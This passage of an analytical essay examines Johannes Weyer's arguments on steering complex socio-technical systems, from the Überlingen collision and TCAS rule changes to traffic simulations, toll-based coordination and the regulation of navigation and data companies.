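Responsibility for the contradictory rules was harder to assign, because ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines had all contributed to them. The Swiss trial dealt only with Skyguide's staff, but Spanish civil courts later held the American makers of TCAS liable to some of the victims' families.

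Weyer's point about the pilot describes the rules better than the verdicts. The rules in force in 2002 left the final choice to the commander, and the controller's responsibility ended once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow TCAS. Under American guidance, a crew that did not respond to a TCAS command effectively took responsibility for the aircraft's safety. The pilot was therefore formally responsible for a choice that other people's contradictory instructions had created.

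### Could the conflict be repaired?

The simplest fix was to decide in advance which system takes priority. On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS commands even when they conflict with a controller's instructions. ICAO changed its procedures to require this in November 2003, except where following the command would endanger the aircraft.

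Weyer and Reineke had written that one can rely on central control or on self-coordination, but not on both at once. Aviation now uses them in turn, which weakens Weyer's argument considerably. The controller keeps aircraft apart until a collision is about half a minute away, TCAS has priority until the danger has passed, and the controller then takes over again. In his 2008 paper, Weyer still wrote that pilots must choose between the two systems "today", although ICAO had settled the question in principle more than four years earlier.

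Even with a rule, the pilot has to act within five seconds, possibly while a controller is urgently telling them to do the opposite. That takes practice, so the BFU also asked for better training.

Engineers have made the system cope better with crews who disobey it. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could already reverse its commands, and Weyer and Reineke wrote that nobody could determine why it had not done so at Überlingen. The BFU explains that a reversal was possible only if, among other conditions, the aircraft that was originally lower was more than 100 feet above the other. At Überlingen both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so this condition was never met. The command to the Boeing to descend faster brought them closer together.

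Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. Eurocontrol tested it on the Überlingen data and found that it would have reversed the commands in time if the Boeing crew had followed the new one. A later form of the correction became part of TCAS version 7.1, which European rules required on existing airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Weyer could fairly have cited this delay as evidence for his view that society tests new technology on itself.

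Other changes have moved more of the task to machines. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that can carry out TCAS commands itself, much like the direct link that Weyer and Reineke imagined. Most airliners still use TCAS, but standards for a successor, ACAS X, have existed since 2018. Its designers use a computer model of many possible encounters to work out the best commands in advance, and store them in a table for the device to use in flight.

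The missing link between TCAS and controllers has proved harder to fix. The BFU recommended in 2004 that aircraft send TCAS commands automatically to controllers. Some control centres now display them, but no worldwide rule requires it, and many controllers still depend on the pilot's radio call. Weyer's criticism of this missing link has held up better than his others. A controller who does not know that TCAS has issued a command can still give a contradictory order, even if the pilot now knows to ignore it.

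Since the repairs, pilots have much less of a second-order decision to make, so the human decision maker has not returned in the way Weyer feared. But regulators achieved this by giving a device's command priority over a controller's order and leaving the pilot little room to disagree. This transfers real authority to machines in an emergency, and the Überlingen evidence suggests that it makes flying safer.

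## Can complex systems still be steered?

Two modes of governance clashed at Überlingen: central control from the ground and self-coordination between aircraft. Weyer thought other systems would face the same choice once all their members could exchange data in real time.

### Rochlin's three phases

Weyer started from the work of Gene Rochlin, an American researcher on organisations and computers. In *Trapped in the Net* (1997), as Weyer and Reineke summarise it, Rochlin divides the recent history of management into three phases, each with its own kind of computer. In the 1950s and 1960s, the age of the mainframe, organisations planned centrally and passed orders down a hierarchy. In the 1970s and 1980s, personal computers helped smaller units to organise themselves. Since the 1990s, networks have allowed headquarters to control units that still look independent. (In 2008 Weyer moved the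 middle phase to the 1980s and 1990s, so the boundaries are rough.)

Rochlin called this last kind of control "micromanagement". Weyer's example is the stock-control system of a large retail group, which lets headquarters intervene directly in the smallest details. This works only if every branch follows standardised procedures.

Rochlin blamed the pursuit of efficiency more than computers. As an organisation becomes more efficient, it uses up its "slack", the spare capacity that gives people room to respond to surprises, learn and invent. He preferred self-organisation because well-trained people on the spot can handle emergencies that the designers of a central system did not foresee. Weyer accepted that micromanagement might make sense in logistics, but asked whether anyone should extend it to private life without a second thought.

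### Central control or self-coordination?

Under central control, a centre collects data on everyone's location and plans, such as their destinations and departure times, and works out how to make the best use of the whole system. Weyer thought this could largely prevent traffic jams and flight delays. But people would have to follow the centre's plan even when they could do better by ignoring it. The centre would also have to monitor and control each vehicle in real time to stop drivers from using other people's time slots. Following Mattern, Weyer called this "totalitarian" control.

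Under decentralised self-coordination, each participant looks for the best solution on the spot, and nobody needs an overview of the whole system. For example, a driver follows a navigation device that receives the latest traffic reports, or two aircraft coordinate an avoiding manoeuvre through the collision avoidance system TCAS. The usual argument for this mode, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that participants know things an outside controller does not and have more reason to make a solution work if they gain from it.

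Weyer and Reineke objected that such a solution only has to suit the participants. Drivers who avoid a jam by cutting through a residential area solve their own problem but make things worse for the residents. Machines can produce unwanted results too. In a chapter of Dolata and Werle's *Gesellschaft und die Macht der Technik* (2007), Stephan Cramer and Weyer describe a container terminal where driverless vehicles coordinate their own routes and sometimes bunch together.

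### A hundred drivers

A simple example, which is not Weyer's, makes the choice clearer. Suppose 100 drivers are going to the same town. The main road always takes 60 minutes. The short cut is narrow, and each driver who uses it adds 0.6 minutes to the travel time for everyone on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 10 drivers and 60 minutes with all 100.

If the drivers decide for themselves, they all end up on the short cut, because it is faster as long as even one driver is still on the main road. The trip then takes everyone 60 minutes, the same as if the short cut did not exist. No one has made a mistake, and no one can get there faster by changing roads.

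If a control centre sends half of the drivers each way, the 50 on the short cut need 30 minutes and the 50 on the main road need 60, an average of 45. This is the best possible average, because the total travel time with *n* drivers on the short cut is 0.6*n*² + 60(100 − *n*) minutes, which is lowest when *n* is 50. Nobody is worse off than before, because the drivers on the main road would have needed 60 minutes anyway.

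Drivers on the main road can still see that others get there in half the time. If one of them sneaks onto the short cut, the trip there takes 30.6 minutes with 51 drivers, which saves that driver 29.4 minutes. The 50 drivers already there lose 0.6 minutes each and will hardly notice. But if everyone on the main road does the same, the journey takes 60 minutes again. To prevent this, the centre has to know which road each driver should be on and where each car is, and it needs some way to stop or punish those who disobey.

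Weyer and Reineke called this kind of dilemma a "double trap". Self-organised systems may get out of control, perhaps irreversibly. But if society builds controls to prevent this, those controls may become totalitarian and destroy the capacity for self-organisation. In the example, uncontrolled traffic delays each driver by an average of 15 minutes. Controlling it would mean a system that can track and stop every car, which its operator could also use for purposes unrelated to traffic.

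The example also has a less drastic solution. If the short cut carries a toll that drivers consider as bad as 30 minutes of extra travel, they will split evenly by themselves. With an even split, 30 minutes on the short cut plus the toll is no better than 60 minutes on the main road. The toll can be collected in cash, without recording anyone's name or destination. Weyer and Reineke mention road pricing as an existing practice, but do not consider whether it offers a partial way out of the trap they describe.

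It does loosen it, but it has drawbacks. Drivers who can't afford the toll will always be the ones on the main road, unless the operator shares out the revenue. The right toll also depends on conditions. If roadworks lengthen the main road to 80 minutes, the best toll rises to the equivalent of 40 minutes. The operator therefore needs live data and has to keep changing the toll, and Weyer had complained that changing prices and speed limits leave people unable to plan.

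### Luhmann's doubt and Willke's answer

An authority that sets a toll assumes it can get the result it wants. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that anyone could steer a modern society. In his theory, society consists of subsystems such as politics, the economy and science. Each works by its own logic and cannot intervene in how the others operate. When a parliament passes a law, for example, a company will respond to it as a cost or an opportunity. In a passage that Weyer quotes in his 2017 report, Luhmann wrote that the idea of steering "collides hard" with this division of society.

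Helmut Willke, another German systems theorist, thought the danger was too great to leave it at that. In the 1980s he warned that societies could lose control over themselves and create risks that would irreversibly endanger them. He proposed "decentralised context steering", which means changing the conditions under which a subsystem operates so that it has an incentive to change itself. The toll works this way, since it changes the price of a road and leaves the choice of route to the driver.

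Weyer and Reineke questioned what entitles or enables one subsystem to set the conditions for the rest if, as Luhmann argued, no subsystem stands above the others. This is a serious problem for Willke's theory, because he wanted to keep Luhmann's picture of society, but it matters less in practice. A government can tax petrol without a view of society from above if it has enough power to collect the tax. It may still misjudge how people will respond, so Luhmann's doubt remains a good reason to expect surprises.

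Luhmann's argument also applies better to some kinds of steering than to others. It concerns the relation between politics and, say, a large internet company, so it has little bearing on whether a traffic centre can direct cars, which is partly an engineering question that researchers can test.

### Do mixed forms escape the trap?

Weyer and Reineke hoped that a combination of the two modes might be as flexible as self-organisation and as effective as central control. They admitted that nobody knew whether it would work. The management researchers Nonaka and Takeuchi had described successful companies that combined the two, but those companies relied on teams who met face to face. Weyer doubted that the companies' experience would carry over to systems full of machines.

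In Dolata and Werle's volume, Cramer and Weyer raised a similar doubt about the container terminal. A terminal is a closed system whose vehicles follow their programs, whereas a road is open to anyone, including people who ignore the rules. Even in the terminal, people had to deal with disruptions. The operators had planned for one supervisor but ended up using two.

Weyer's group in Dortmund later built computer models to compare the modes, and Weyer presents the results in the 2017 report. The first model simulates traffic around the city's football stadium before a match. The control centre can close roads ("hard" control), put recommendations on signs ("soft" control) or leave the drivers alone. The drivers range from obedient ones, who give up their plans when they see a sign, to stubborn ones, who don't. The researchers ran the model 6,000 times with different mixtures of drivers and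 measured, among other things, how much the average speed fluctuated at places prone to jams.

| | Realistic mixture | More obedient drivers | More stubborn drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road closures | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Recommendations | 10.2 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| No intervention | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 |

Weyer had expected self-coordination to do well, since much of the literature favours it, but it came last on average. He emphasises that recommendations, a form of soft control, worked very well when more drivers were obedient. But with a realistic mixture of drivers, shown in the first column, recommendations made traffic no steadier than leaving people alone, and compulsory road closures did best.

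The second model, SimCo, simulates travel in a medium-sized city and bases its travellers' preferences on a survey of 506 people. Soft control meant incentives such as higher prices for driving, and hard control meant bans. Incentives cut the share of car use from 62 to 37 per cent, bans cut it to 52 per cent, and the two combined cut it to 39 per cent. Research Outreach's *Real-time societies* (2020) presents SimCo as a way to find out which mode of governance works best. But the simulated travellers choose whatever suits their preferences, so they respond to incentives by design. The comparison also depends on how high the researchers set the prices and how many roads the bans cover.

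Weyer concedes that his group did not test how the stadium traffic would cope with a crisis. This is a large gap because Rochlin's main argument for self-organisation was that it handles the unexpected better. The models suggest that some central steering improves traffic on an ordinary Saturday afternoon, but they do not show what happens when a bridge closes or the control centre itself fails.

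Electricity networks offer a more promising mix of central and decentralised control. Weyer describes a German proposal that works like a traffic light. In the green phase the market runs the network, in the yellow phase the participants negotiate, and in the red phase the centre gives orders to prevent a blackout. Aviation does the opposite, where the onboard system TCAS takes over from the ground controller in an emergency. Since January 2024, German rules have let network operators temporarily throttle new heat pumps and car chargers when a local line is close to overload. They must leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts, and the owners pay lower network charges in return.

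An arrangement like this gives the centre real power but limits when and how far the centre can use it. This answers much of the worry about totalitarian control, provided someone independent can check whether the emergency was genuine. Weyer and Reineke presented the trap as a choice between too little control and too much, and paid little attention to such legal limits.

### An experiment that may be hard to stop

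Weyer saw society as a laboratory in which people would have to find the right mixture by trial rather than through theory alone. Weyer and Reineke expected this to take at least 15 years for hybrid systems, with incidents and accidents along the way. New institutions, including new ways of controlling such systems, would probably take longer. They called for carefully conducted experiments because it is almost impossible to abolish a technology once it is in use.

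The history of TCAS suggests that 15 years may be too short. The United States made TCAS compulsory on large passenger aircraft from the end of 1993, but Europe did not require the improved reversal function on existing airliners until 22 years later.

The claim about irreversibility should distinguish between a technology and its effects. Deutsche Bahn withdrew its new fares after seven months, and Germany shut down its last nuclear power stations in April 2023. Weyer himself later wrote about deliberately dismantling old systems, and warned that those who benefit from them usually resist. But the nuclear waste is still there, and nobody can undo a fatal accident. If a society switches off a control system after 20 years, few people may remember how to manage without it.

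### The forecast for 2020

In his 2008 paper, Weyer extended the trends in road, rail and air traffic to 2020. All three were becoming more automated. Rail and air had been under strict central control but were starting to leave more decisions to individual vehicles, while road traffic had always largely coordinated itself and was moving towards more central control. He therefore expected the three to converge on mixtures of central control and self-coordination, though he called this extrapolation speculative.

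Weyer was partly right about road traffic. As of 2026, drivers routinely use phones and navigation devices that send their positions to companies such as Google and TomTom and receive suggested routes. Cities have also added incentives. New York, for example, began charging drivers to enter southern Manhattan in January 2025. But no central body assigns routes to ordinary drivers. In several American cities, robotaxi companies direct only their own fleets.

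Air traffic has changed less than Weyer expected. He had in mind "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft while controllers mostly watch. Airlines can now plan more direct routes through much of Europe's upper airspace, but their crews still need a controller's clearance. In 2026 controllers still keep airliners apart, and TCAS remains a last resort.

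Railways have, if anything, moved towards more central control. European countries are gradually installing a common train control system called ETCS. In its more advanced form, a control centre sets by radio how far each train may go, and the on-board computer brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far. Freight wagons that set their own points, which Weyer mentioned as a coming development, have not become the norm.

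The three systems have not converged as Weyer predicted. The term "mixed control" is also so broad that it is hard to say what would have refuted his forecast. By his own account, aviation already combined a central controller with decentralised coordination when he made the forecast.

### The real-time society

By 2019 Weyer contrasted the two modes less sharply. In *Die Echtzeitgesellschaft*, he argued that the lines between steering and self-steering, and between planning and acting, were blurring. People once went through the steps of a decision one after another, often with long gaps between them. In a real-time society, digital technology lets all the steps happen almost at once. A traveller used to plan a journey with a road atlas or a railway timetable, but an app now finds a new route as soon as something goes wrong.

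Much of the planning moves to the people who program the algorithms. According to Weyer, nobody knows today what actions those programs will lead to tomorrow. He thinks this way of life makes people more flexible, but also puts them under more time pressure and makes wrong decisions more likely.

Weyer had explained in the 2017 report how a navigation company turns its users' data into a recommendation for each of them. He called this the central control of decentralised systems, the mode Rochlin had feared, but he now described it more favourably. The centre does not try to dictate every detail, as planned economies did, and drivers can ignore its advice.

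Weyer still saw a danger in guiding drivers by app. Drivers see only the company's picture of the traffic, have little time to think, and may have no other plan if the app fails. He expected many of them to follow its recommendations more or less blindly. Such compliance makes the system more effective, as his stadium model suggests, but leaves the drivers' freedom less meaningful.

Helbing (2017), in *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens*, drew a more radical conclusion from similar worries. People need filters to cope with the amount of data, and whoever builds the filters can influence their decisions. Since nobody can count on those in charge to be benevolent, Helbing argued for distributed control and public participation. Weyer's simulations do not refute this argument, because they measure how well traffic flows when the people running the control centre want it to flow,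 and Helbing is worried about people in charge who have other aims.

Weyer's book has a chapter on the politics of the real-time society, and the 2017 report sets out his remedies in detail. Weyer argues that no state, however powerful, can control a company like Google step by step, because it lacks the inside knowledge. He thinks it should use indirect methods instead, much as Willke had proposed. His model is how the American stock market regulator deals with corruption. A company faces severe penalties if its staff break the law, but much lighter ones if it can prove that it did everything possible to prevent this. Weyer wants governments to treat misuse of personal data the same way, so that companies have a strong interest in policing themselves.

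For longer-term change, Weyer draws on "transition management", an approach Dutch researchers developed to make whole systems, such as energy or transport, more sustainable. The state protects new technologies while people try them out, brings manufacturers and users together, and supports the change with limits, quotas or subsidies. He also warns that the state may back the wrong technology and that powerful companies may block an agreement.

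The European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, follows a similar logic to Weyer's penalties. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the authorities must consider what precautions it took. But a regulator still has to find out whether the company follows those precautions in practice, which requires some of the inside knowledge that Weyer says regulators lack.

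Penalties also work best when someone has done something wrong. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers through a quiet street, the company may have broken no law and misused no data, and each driver has taken the fastest route. To protect the residents, a city has to close the street, charge drivers to use it or make the company change its recommendations. Each measure requires a political decision about how to weigh drivers' time against residents' peace and quiet.
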